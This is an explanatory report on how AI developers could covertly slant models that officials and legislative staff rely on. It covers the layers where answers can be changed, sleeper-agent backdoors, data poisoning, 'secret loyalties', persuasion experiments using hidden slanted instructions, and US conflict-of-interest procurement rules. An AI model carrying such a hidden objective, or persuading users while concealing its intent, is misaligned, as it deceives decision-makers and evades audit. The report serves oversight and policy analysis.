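# Covert developer steering of AI models used in political decisions: conflict-of-interest rules, public cases and means of verification

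## What is covert developer steering, and how could it reach a political decision?

Covert developer steering is a deliberate, undisclosed change that an AI company makes to a model to make its answers favour an outcome someone wants. It becomes a political problem when the answers influence decisions about law, public spending, enforcement, war or votes. Officials, legislators' staff and voters now ask commercial chatbots about these matters. The chatbots run on large language models (programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text). The companies that make these chatbots often stand to gain or lose from what those people decide.

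Suppose an aide in the US House of Representatives has to brief a member on the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in 2026. The bill would require major AI companies to keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so in an emergency. The aide pastes the text into ChatGPT and asks for the main arguments on both sides. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one of the companies the law would bind.

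The chatbot's summary could be slanted even if every sentence in it is true. It might leave out the best argument for the bill, or put it last in half a line, or give a figure for each objection and none for the replies. An aide who had read the hearing record would notice, but this aide asked the chatbot because there was no time to read it, so the summary goes into the memo for the member.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI has tilted ChatGPT's answers on this bill, but congressional staff do use AI tools to summarise legislation and prepare for hearings, according to a CNBC analysis reported in Gizmodo's *What Is Congress’s Favorite AI Tool?* ChatGPT accounted for $100,580 of the $113,740 that the House spent on named AI vendors in the year to March 31, 2026. These sums are small, but they almost certainly understate use because they exclude the Senate, free accounts and tools bundled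 with larger software contracts.

### Steering, and what makes it covert

Steering is a deliberate change to a model that moves its answers towards an outcome someone wants. Models also lean in many ways that nobody chose, and these don't count as steering. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, gives an example. Its researchers wrote a prompt like one an official might write, asked for an evidence-based answer, and varied the politician whom the official was supposedly addressing. In one test, switching between a centre-left and a centre-right politician reversed the answer to which policy the evidence "most strongly supports". Other tests showed no such effect. A ministry should worry about this, but presumably nobody at the developer wanted it. The likelier cause is sycophancy, the tendency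 of models to fit their answers to the user's apparent preferences.

The person who wants a particular outcome need not work for the AI company. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, names the executive branch as its main concern. The executive branch buys AI models, licenses chip exports and enforces antitrust law. A company that depends so heavily on the executive branch may slant its model in the way it expects officials to like, without being asked.

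Companies also steer openly. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that Microsoft designed Copilot, its assistant for office software, to refuse political requests, and that an aide who asks it to criticise a party gets a message declining to do so. This fits the definition of steering above, but the user can see it. Steering is covert when the company does not disclose it to the customer, the user or any auditor. Some cases are less clear. A company might tell an agency's procurement office about a rule but not the staff who read the answers. The staff would not know about the rule, but somebody outside the company would, and could object.

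### Developer, vendor and deploying agency

In the aide's case, one company trains the model, sells access to it and runs the service. Government purchases often divide these roles among several organizations. The developer is the company that trains a model and can change its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The vendor sells access to the model, and the deploying agency is the public body whose staff use it.

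In Britain's Redbox, different organisations held these roles. The consultancy Accenture helped build it as a "wrapper" around models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and civil servants used it to research and summarise documents. AlgorithmWatch puts its use in summer 2025 at over 6,000 people and 30,000 messages a week; by October the government was winding it down. An official who distrusted a Redbox answer would have had trouble finding out who had shaped it. The civil service could check its own instructions to the model and Accenture could check the wrapper, but neither could inspect the model's weights.

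The US government buys through intermediaries too. The General Services Administration (GSA) handles purchasing for much of the federal government, and its *Buy SI* page ("SI" is short for "super intelligence") directs agencies that want Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT to a reseller. Sometimes the developer is barely visible to the user. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Claude runs inside Microsoft's Copilot, Amazon's Bedrock platform and the software of the data company Palantir, all of which federal agencies use widely. Someone who opens Copilot may be reading Claude's output without having chosen it.

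Switzerland's GovGPT builds on Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes. Meta cannot alter a copy that someone has already downloaded, but anything Meta trained into the model remains in that copy.

### The layers at which a company can change an answer

An answer depends on a good deal of machinery that the aide never sees, and a company can intervene in seven places.

The earliest point at which a developer can steer a model is the training data, the text the model learns from. A developer that drops one kind of source, or includes more of another, shifts what the model will later produce on the subject. Outsiders can attempt something similar by placing text on the public web. *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), describes such attempts as hit-and-miss, because outsiders cannot know what will survive the developer's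 filters. The developer controls those filters, so it does not have to guess. The report also cites work by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, though that experiment did not test political opinions.

In later training, staff show the model examples of good answers and reward it for producing more like them. This stage shapes much of a chatbot's manner, including how it handles contested questions. Banerjee and Aarne note that most of this material is private, so an attacker would usually need access from inside the company. They also think companies probably vet it less strictly than web text. The need for inside access limits outsiders but not the developer, and lighter vetting would make the developer's own steering easier to miss.

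Someone who controls the stored files can also replace the weights with those of another model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding against this with signatures at each stage of development and with checksums, short codes that are computed from a file and change if any part of it changes. Crude tampering, such as setting some of the weights to zero, is even easier to spot because it damages the model's measured performance.

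The remaining layers are outside the model and don't change its weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's message, usually where the user can't see it. Adding a sentence there can change the answers everyone gets from the product that same afternoon, and the best-known public cases, involving xAI's chatbot Grok, arose at this layer. Another layer is search. Many chatbots look up documents before answering, and the ranking of results determines which think tank's analysis of the bill goes into the summary. If the ranking is slanted, the aide gets a lopsided account even when the model reproduces its sources faithfully.

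Routing, the least familiar layer, decides which of several models behind one product name answers a question. The routing software can send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, but it could also sort by subject or customer. Output filters are the last layer. They check a finished answer and block or replace it. Copilot's refusals seem to come from a filter, but training or a system prompt could produce the same message, and the aide who receives it cannot tell which one did.

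| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Whom the change reaches | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer; to a lesser degree, outsiders who publish text | Months, since a new model has to learn from it | Every user of that model and of models built on it | Data records, if the developer kept them; a diffuse effect in the weights |
| Later training | The developer's staff; a customer too, where the developer sells custom training | Days to weeks | Every user of the new version, or one customer with its own version | Training files and logs inside the company; altered weights |
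| Weights | Whoever controls the stored files | Minutes to hours, once a replacement exists | Everyone whose requests go to those files | A checksum that no longer matches, for anyone in a position to compute it |
| System prompt | The developer in its own app; a vendor or agency in products it builds | Minutes | All users of one product, or a chosen group | An edit history inside the company; nothing in the weights |
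| Search and source selection | The developer or its search supplier | Minutes to hours | Users whose questions set off a search | Links to what the search returned; only internal logs of what it passed over |
| Routing | Whoever runs the service | Minutes | As few as one account or one subject | Server logs; perhaps a model name in the reply, which the vendor itself supplies |
| Output filters | Whoever runs the service | Minutes to days | Users whose answers match the filter | A visible refusal, or a silent edit that appears only in logs |

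The slow layers reach nearly everyone and change the model's weights, which somebody could in principle keep and study. Fast layers such as the system prompt leave the weights unchanged, so an agency with a perfect copy of them still could not tell what the system prompt said last Tuesday. A company can also reverse a fast change quickly. If it tilted the model's answers for the two weeks before a committee vote and then stopped, anyone who tested the product a month later would find no sign of it unless someone had saved the earlier answers.

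### Three kinds of hidden objective

Banerjee and Aarne are concerned with slants that sit in the model itself, and they sort these into three kinds.

Systematic ideological bias is the bluntest kind, in which the model leans the same way whenever a topic comes up. Their example is a model whose training data an attacker has doctored so that its answers favour the Chinese Communist Party. They consider this kind the least worrying because an evaluator can expose it by asking many politically sensitive questions. They concede that people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, which makes any official test of neutrality itself political. The aide's case adds a further difficulty, because tests of political bias mostly look for familiar divisions, such as left against right or one country's official line against another's. A model biased only on a single commercial question, such as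 the legal liability of AI developers, could pass all of these tests.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. In a 2024 experiment described by the Foundation for American Innovation, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Straightforward attempts to train the behaviour away failed. An evaluator who never supplies the condition sees only normal behaviour, which is why Banerjee and Aarne rate backdoors as harder to detect than a general bias. In political work, the condition might be the subject of a bill or signs that the user works for a legislature.

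A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, which someone has deliberately trained into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests whenever an opportunity arises, without needing a trigger. "Loyalty" is a metaphor for this trained disposition and implies nothing about feelings. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a hypothetical model that analyses intelligence competently except where the material would incriminate the favoured actor. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model must be, and much less in how someone plants it, because the model has to recognise for itself when the actor's interests are at stake. They judged that the models of the time could not yet scheme in this way on anyone's behalf but might soon be able to. Newer models may already have this ability.

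The typology fits developer steering imperfectly. Banerjee and Aarne write mainly about attacks on an AI company. They think foreign states are the most likely attackers, and most of their defences (access controls, tamper-proof logs, signed files) protect the company from intruders and rogue staff. They do single out executives, who can often override security controls and give a business reason for unusual access. But a change ordered by a company's leadership is authorised, so the altered weights will carry a valid signature, which shows that the company approved the file but not why. The typology also leaves out the layers around the model, where a line of instructions or a reordered list of sources can slant the output without any hidden objective.

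### Where models already inform political work

The US federal government has bought these products at steep discounts. Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates terms for all agencies at once. As of November 25, 2026, GSA listed Gemini at $0.47 per agency, Grok at $0.42 and the search chatbot Perplexity at $0.25, with discounts of 50% on ChatGPT and 40% on Claude for agencies that pay by use. State, local, territorial and tribal governments may buy ChatGPT and Claude on the same terms. The cheap offers are temporary, though *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google has extended its offer twice, most recently to February 28, 2027. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes agencies contending with their dependence on promotional pricing. Anthropic got its new agreement in October 2026, while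 it was fighting the Pentagon in court.

GSA refers to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, a figure that measures availability more than use. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young finding that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70% of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, use language models and have four AI tools to choose from.

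Congress uses much the same products. In March 2026 the Senate's chief information officer approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for work with Senate data. The approval memo, reproduced in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use in the Senate*, recommends Copilot for summarising information, preparing briefing material and conducting research. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the Senate does not authorise its offices to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate on AI safety. Any covert steering would therefore reach those offices through chatbots' answers. The House also permits Claude. It bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and staff were using roughly half of them by the following summer.

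Some of this use is close to the substance of legislation. One aide told The Washington Post that he used Copilot to write appropriations amendments, and that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help draft questions for them. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill into the public record with Claude's name and a time-stamp still attached. People outside the office know which company's model wrote the summary only because of that mistake.

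Records of chatbot use are no better in Europe. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry said he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements may be sincere, but there is no public record of this daily influence on a minister's thinking.

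Covert steering carries higher stakes when the military uses the model. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million per company, for AI tools for national security missions (Government Executive, 2025). Goodwin and Salem add that the Palantir platforms containing Claude were being used in connection with operations involving Iran. Current policy requires a human in the loop, but the Foundation for American Innovation argues that people delegate more to these systems with every gain in speed and reliability, so fewer people would have a chance to catch a slant in what an analyst reads before it influenced a strike.

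Albania has gone further on the civilian side, at least in name. Its government designed an AI system, Diella, to handle public procurement and presents it as a minister. In the American cases, a model helps someone write a memo and an official then decides. If software compares the bids itself, a slant can affect which bid wins without a memo for a sceptical colleague to read first.

### Four conditions for harm

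Steering harms a political decision only when the company can change the answers, has a motive to do so and conceals the change, and the people who receive the answers rely on them.

A developer that runs its own service can almost certainly steer the model at all seven layers, and a reseller or integrator can do so at some of them.

Whether developers have a motive is more arguable. AI companies care what Congress does: OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up 82.5% from a year earlier, and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million, according to figures from the watchdog Issue One quoted by Gizmodo. That doesn't mean either would tamper with its own product. Lobbying is legal and publicly recorded, whereas a company caught slanting its model's answers to legislators could lose the government and many other customers. The Foundation for American Innovation adds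 that the executive branch has a strong incentive to catch a model that favours its maker. These are decent reasons for restraint, but they all depend on a real chance of being caught.

Steering is harder to conceal in training than in a system prompt, because a slanted training run involves many staff and leaves files behind, whereas one person may be able to edit the prompt in a few minutes. Outsiders would struggle to notice either. In one experiment, auditors who could only question a model failed to find a goal that researchers had planted in it.

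The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Six in ten use it at least once a day, most often for background research, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). "Informs" is a weak word, and it would take experiments to measure how far a slanted model shifts opinions. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI but not to generate final products, and she holds unannounced spot checks. Such checks can catch a speech that a chatbot wrote, but they are much less likely to catch a consideration it left out of background research. Verifying the AI's facts does not help either, since each fact in a selective summary may be correct. Senator Tommy Tuberville, who questions ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives, told The Washington Post that you cannot know whether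 its answers are fully correct, "but they put you on the right path."

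## How far can a slanted model move a political decision?

In experiments, chatbots instructed to favour one side have moved people's political opinions by several points on a 100-point scale in under ten minutes, and changed how they divided a public budget. Nearly all participants were paid volunteers from the general public. Nobody seems to have run such a test on ministers, civil servants or legislators' staff, so the effect on a real government decision can only be inferred.

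### Chatbots that argue a case

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), measured open persuasion. It paired each of 76,977 UK adults with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, their opinions shifted by an average of 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimate that a model using every technique that worked would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing.

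Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, while telling the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a plain instruction to persuade. The developer's later training had a larger effect than either. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. Whether or not OpenAI intended this, anyone who kept using GPT-4o got a more persuasive product under the same name.

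The newer version also made fewer accurate claims, but false claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

Opinions about well-known politicians move less. In a study by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, whereas political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage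 point. Accounts differ on which candidate's voters moved more. Waldron gives 3.9 points for likely Trump voters and 1.5 for likely Harris voters, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives about 2.3 for Trump voters and almost 4 for Harris voters.

The same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118). A version about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit shifts. The most likely explanation for these larger shifts is that Americans had already heard most of what a chatbot could tell them about Trump. A slanted model may therefore have more influence on issues few people have heard much about, such as a clause in a procurement bill.

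*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI models with political advertising in one survey, which is more reliable than comparing figures from different studies. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and used models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first, conversations with the models raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. Some of that gap may reflect the longer time people spent with the chatbot. In the second experiment, the effect ranged from 11.8 points for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

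Across both experiments, a model declined to argue its assigned side in only one conversation. A company could therefore steer such a model with a few lines in the system prompt, without retraining it.

These results are an uncertain guide to covert steering. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the candidate study knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them wary. But a model that has to appear neutral can't argue as hard.

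### Hidden slants and actual choices

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most closely matches covert steering of a political decision. The researchers randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none. The slant came from instructions that participants couldn't see, and nobody told them that the model might be biased.

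In one task, participants gave their opinion on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage with stricter rules on divorce), then questioned an AI model and answered again. Four in five began by asking what the subject was, as a busy aide might, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. Even so, the slanted models shifted opinions in their own direction, relative to a neutral model, in five of eight comparisons. In the other three, either the slanted model was pushing people towards a view they already held, or the neutral model had also moved them to the left, so the liberal model had little to add.

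In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. They proposed a split, received the model's feedback, discussed it and then made a final allocation. The table gives the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, for participants whose model leaned against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
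|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The Democrats moved roughly $8 of every $100 from education and welfare to public safety and veterans after an average of five exchanges with a model that is primitive by today's standards. Only four of the eight changes differ clearly from those in the neutral group, so the individual figures are rough, but the overall shift towards each model's slant was highly statistically significant. The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis. The conservative model's messages focused on citizens' safety, for instance, and the liberal model's on a more equitable society.

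A model may be able to move a political decision by changing emphasis without changing the facts. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 people whether US defence spending should rise or fall. The chatbots all had the same accurate budget information and differed only in the values their hidden instructions told them to appeal to. On average, preferences moved in the direction of the framing, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered one issue and 178 of its 514 recruits dropped out or failed to meet its requirements. A slant on a technical question, such as audit requirements for AI companies, would probably provoke less resistance, since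 few people have partisan views on it.

The best evidence on how much concealment weakens AI persuasion comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would give. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one, and when the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% did. Concealment thus roughly halved the effect beyond chance, but concealed promotion still worked much better than search ranking.

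A chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally got only 26.8%. This suggests that reordering a list of sources would steer an aide less than slanting the account of what they contain. But people presumably care less about an e-book than about a bill, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to political decisions.

Steering can also influence people as they write. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 2,582 people, giving participants biased suggestions as they wrote about social questions. The views participants expressed moved towards the AI's position, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. If an aide drafts a memo with such a tool, the slant could affect both the memo and the aide's own opinion.

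*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) went beyond opinions to study political acts. Its models were told to get people to sign real UK petitions without revealing that aim.

### Noticing, warnings and knowledge of AI

In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54% of those who used a slanted model said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. The slant moved them about as much as it moved the rest. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing the bias, but noticing it clearly didn't fully protect people.

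The book buyers noticed bias far less often. Of those who used the openly promotional chatbot, 22.3% reported any bias, compared with 14.6% of those who used the one that hid its intent. Salvi and colleagues also scored how accurately participants identified the promoted books, counting people who saw no bias as zero, and participants who used the concealed version scored 9.5%. The higher rate in the political study may reflect its cruder model, but in both cases a customer can't rely on users to report bias.

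When the researchers warned shoppers beforehand and labeled each promoted book "Sponsored," 55.5% still chose one. This was lower than the share without the warning and labels, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Warning people that a model is biased against their party can make it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT, which argued against it. A message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's own party cut the persuasive effect by 28%. Participants argued back more, and the share who abandoned the misconception fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general message that models have biases which AI companies try to correct had significantly less effect. Because ChatGPT's arguments were accurate in this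 experiment, the warnings made people more resistant to true information.

In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were somewhat less susceptible to the models' slant in a few of the tests. But they rated their own knowledge, and people who know about AI differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that training would protect staff.

### From the public to officials

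None of these experiments recruited officials, legislators' staff or policy analysts as a group. Three differences between them and the volunteers probably matter most.

Expertise should protect some people involved in political decisions from a slanted model. The contrast between the US presidential race and the other contests suggests that people are harder to move when they already know the arguments. A tax lawyer who has worked on one provision for ten years would probably spot a missing objection. A generalist aide who covers six policy areas is more like the participants who had never heard of covenant marriage. That aide also has more reason to ask a chatbot, so the people who rely on a model most are likely to be the easiest to steer.

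Colleagues review much of what officials write, but nobody reviews the answers of a volunteer in an online survey. Review should catch invented statistics and crude partisanship, but it will probably catch a missing argument only if the reviewer knows the subject or has consulted other sources. If the reviewer checks a memo with the same chatbot that helped write it, the chatbot may leave out the same argument again.

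Time pressure can increase a slanted model's influence on political staff, because a deadline gives them a reason to accept the first adequate answer. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sustain long political conversations with AI outside a paid survey, which limits how far their results apply to voters. Staff, however, have a duty to engage with the subject. They may still skip the conversation and ask for a single summary, which would weaken the effect without removing it. In the UK experiments, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The difference was 2.9 points, so the message alone must have moved opinions by about 7 points.

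A legislator's final vote on a prominent bill is probably the hardest decision to shift, since party and constituents have usually settled it. A slanted model could plausibly affect smaller choices that come earlier and get less attention, such as which witnesses to invite, which amendment to draft, or which cost estimate to put in the briefing. Nobody has measured the size of any such effect.

### One model, many advisers

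Human advisers are biased too, but their individual biases tend to cancel out across a large group. A government that replaces them with one model loses this effect, because all the advice then shares the model's bias.

Suppose 100 advisers each lean one way or the other on a policy, with a spread (standard deviation) of 5 points on a 100-point scale. If they lean independently, their leans largely cancel out, and the spread of their average is 5 ÷ √100, or 0.5 points. If they all take their view from a single model, they share a single lean, and the spread of their average stays at 5 points however many advisers there are.

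Real offices fall between these extremes. Suppose the advisers use the same model for only part of their work, so that their leans have a correlation of 0.1. The spread of their average lean is then 5 × √(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 1.65 points, more than three times the figure for independent advisers.

That calculation assumes the model's lean is accidental and could go either way. A developer that steers the model chooses the direction, so if every adviser's opinion shifts by the full 2 points, the average also shifts by 2 points. No single adviser would look unusual, because 2 points is well within the ordinary range of opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* makes a similar point about the public, that a biased model could sway a whole population's position if large numbers of people write with it.

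How far this applies depends on how many models an institution uses. Most of the House's recorded spending on named AI vendors goes to ChatGPT, though many aides also have Copilot.

### The case for small effects

Rand told 404 Media, for *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, that many political scientists think opinions are very hard to change. His *Nature* study gives them some support, because the chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* says about one in 25 US participants reported a different voting intention afterwards, compared with one in 10 in Canada and Poland. One in 25 could still matter in a close race, but only if a large part of the electorate had such conversations.

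The effects also fade. A month later, about a third of the shift remained in the US study and between 36% and 42% in the UK one. This is reassuring for a voter who chats with a model in September and votes in November, but it matters much less for an aide who asks a question in the morning and sends a memo that afternoon, because the memo stays as written. Regular users may also meet the same slant again before the first effect has worn off. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces increasingly large shifts in opinion, although its experiments simulated search results, Twitter and the voice assistant Alexa rather than today's chatbots.

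Many users ignore advice they disagree with. In an experiment on judging facial expressions, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people changed their answer on only 33% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with them. This reduces a slanted model's effect on a group but doesn't remove it. If a model tilts its advice by 6 points and a third of advisers follow it fully while the rest ignore it, the group's average still moves by 2 points.

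In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants worked through decision problems with a chatbot that was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. The conversations nevertheless made choices less polarised on average, so a measurable slant in a model's answers does not guarantee a matching shift in people's choices. But the slant in that experiment followed each user's own opinion. In Fisher and colleagues' study, everyone who used a given model got the same slant, as they would if a developer had steered it, and their choices shifted in that direction.

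Competing sources are probably the best protection. Vargiu and Nai stress that real politics involves many conflicting messages, which these experiments mostly exclude. An aide who also reads a committee report, talks to an opponent of the bill and consults a second developer's model has several chances to find what the first model left out. But the aide has to see those sources before the decision. When Salvi and colleagues later told their shoppers which books the chatbot had been promoting, and offered them a dollar instead, most of those who had chosen to keep their book still kept it.

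## What do conflict-of-interest rules demand of a vendor with a stake in the outcome?

Governments have long bought advice from interested parties, and procurement law has rules about it. In the United States, the main ones are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchasing and calls these conflicts organizational conflicts of interest (OCIs). An OCI exists when a contractor's other business might bias its work for the government or give it an unfair edge over rival bidders. The conflict belongs to the company, so it can exist even if no employee has taken a bribe or noticed where the company's interest lies.

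Conflict-of-interest rules place most of the duties on the contracting officer, the official who awards and signs contracts for an agency and who must find and deal with any conflict. A vendor with a stake may have to stay out of a later competition, accept conditions or lose the contract. But the FAR places no general duty on vendors to declare their interests. A January 2025 proposal would have created one for many contracts, but it has not taken effect.

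### Two principles and three kinds of conflict

*Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers organizational conflicts of interest, rests on two principles: agencies should keep contractors out of conflicting roles that might bias their judgment, and they should prevent unfair competitive advantage. It applies to companies and nonprofits and to every type of purchase, though conflicts are most likely in consulting, management support, technical evaluation and systems engineering. Contracting officers must use common sense and sound discretion in situations that the subpart's rules and examples don't cover.

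Procurement lawyers divide OCIs into biased ground rules, unequal access to information and impaired objectivity, but the subpart uses none of these names. The fullest official definitions are in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a proposal that the Defense Department, GSA and NASA published in the Federal Register that January. In an earlier rule proposal, the Defense Department traced the categories to *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 decision by the GAO, the congressional watchdog that hears many challenges to contract awards.

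Biased ground rules arise when a company helps to write the terms of a competition it could then enter. Subpart 9.5 gives the example of a firm that an agency pays to define the performance it needs from a rocket fuel. If the agency will use that definition to choose a supplier, the firm cannot compete, because it might have favoured a fuel it knew how to make, perhaps without meaning to. The ban has large exceptions. A company that developed a piece of equipment may write the specifications and still sell it, because the government accepts that whoever did the most advanced work will have a head start. A company that describes its own product at the government's request may also sell it.

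A bidder has unequal access to information when it has obtained useful knowledge through the government that its rivals lack. Suppose a firm processes invoices for a naval base, sees what the cleaning contractor charges, and then bids for the cleaning contract itself. It knows the price it has to beat. The cleaning contractor also has an advantage because it knows the buildings, but the 2025 proposal treats such experience as a "natural advantage", not a conflict.

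Impaired objectivity matters most when a government buys advice. Under the proposed definition, it covers a company with "financial or other interests or an incentive to provide other than impartial advice". Suppose an agency hires a consultancy to advise whether to repair or replace a few ageing ferries, and the consultancy's parent company builds ferries. If the consultancy recommends replacement, the agency can't tell how much of that advice reflects the ferries' condition and how much reflects the parent's interest in selling new ones, even though nobody has rigged a competition or seen a rival's prices.

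Subpart 9.5 gives a regulatory example of the same problem. A contractor that helps an agency process licence applications from an industry the agency regulates should not consult for any of the applicants at the same time or for a reasonable period afterwards.

### From finding a conflict to waiving it

The contracting officer must identify potential conflicts as early as possible. Under the subpart, an officer who needs information about likely bidders should first consult the agency's own files and staff and readily available outside sources, such as business directories, credit-rating services and trade journals. In the ferry case, a directory would probably list the parent company's shipyard, but it would not show a plan to buy a shipyard next year. Some agencies fill this gap with their own clauses, and the Federal Register notice cites the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department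 of Energy as two that already require contractors to disclose conflicts.

Next the officer evaluates the conflict, with advice from lawyers and technical specialists. If it is potentially significant, the officer writes an analysis, proposes a way to resolve the conflict, and drafts wording to warn bidders. The chief of the contracting office must approve these before the agency invites bids. But under the same rules, officers should avoid delay, burdensome requests for information and excessive paperwork, and they need a formal record only where a substantive issue exists. An officer who sees no problem may therefore write nothing down, and someone who reads the file later cannot tell whether the officer ruled out a conflict or never considered one.

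The officer must then "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" any significant potential conflict before awarding the contract. *Subpart 9.5* does not define these verbs, and they overlap in practice, but the ferry case shows roughly how they differ.

The agency can avoid the conflict by excluding companies with shipbuilding affiliates, or by having its own engineers make the choice and paying the consultancy only to measure the corrosion. The 2025 proposal recommends work descriptions that leave no room for subjective judgment, and advice from more than one contractor where judgment is necessary.

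The agency neutralises the conflict by removing the incentive, usually through a restriction on future contracts. The consultancy and its parent agree not to sell the agency any ferries, so they would not win an order by recommending that it replace its boats. The restriction must end on a particular date or at an identifiable event, such as the award of the first construction contract.

Mitigation leaves the interest in place but is meant to limit the damage. For instance, an independent subcontractor could compare the costs of repair and replacement, or the agency's engineers could redo the consultancy's calculations. Mitigation works only if someone without the conflict can examine the part of the work where the bias would enter.

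Under the rules, the contracting officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless the conflict cannot be avoided or mitigated. Before withholding the contract, the officer must tell the company why and give it a chance to respond.

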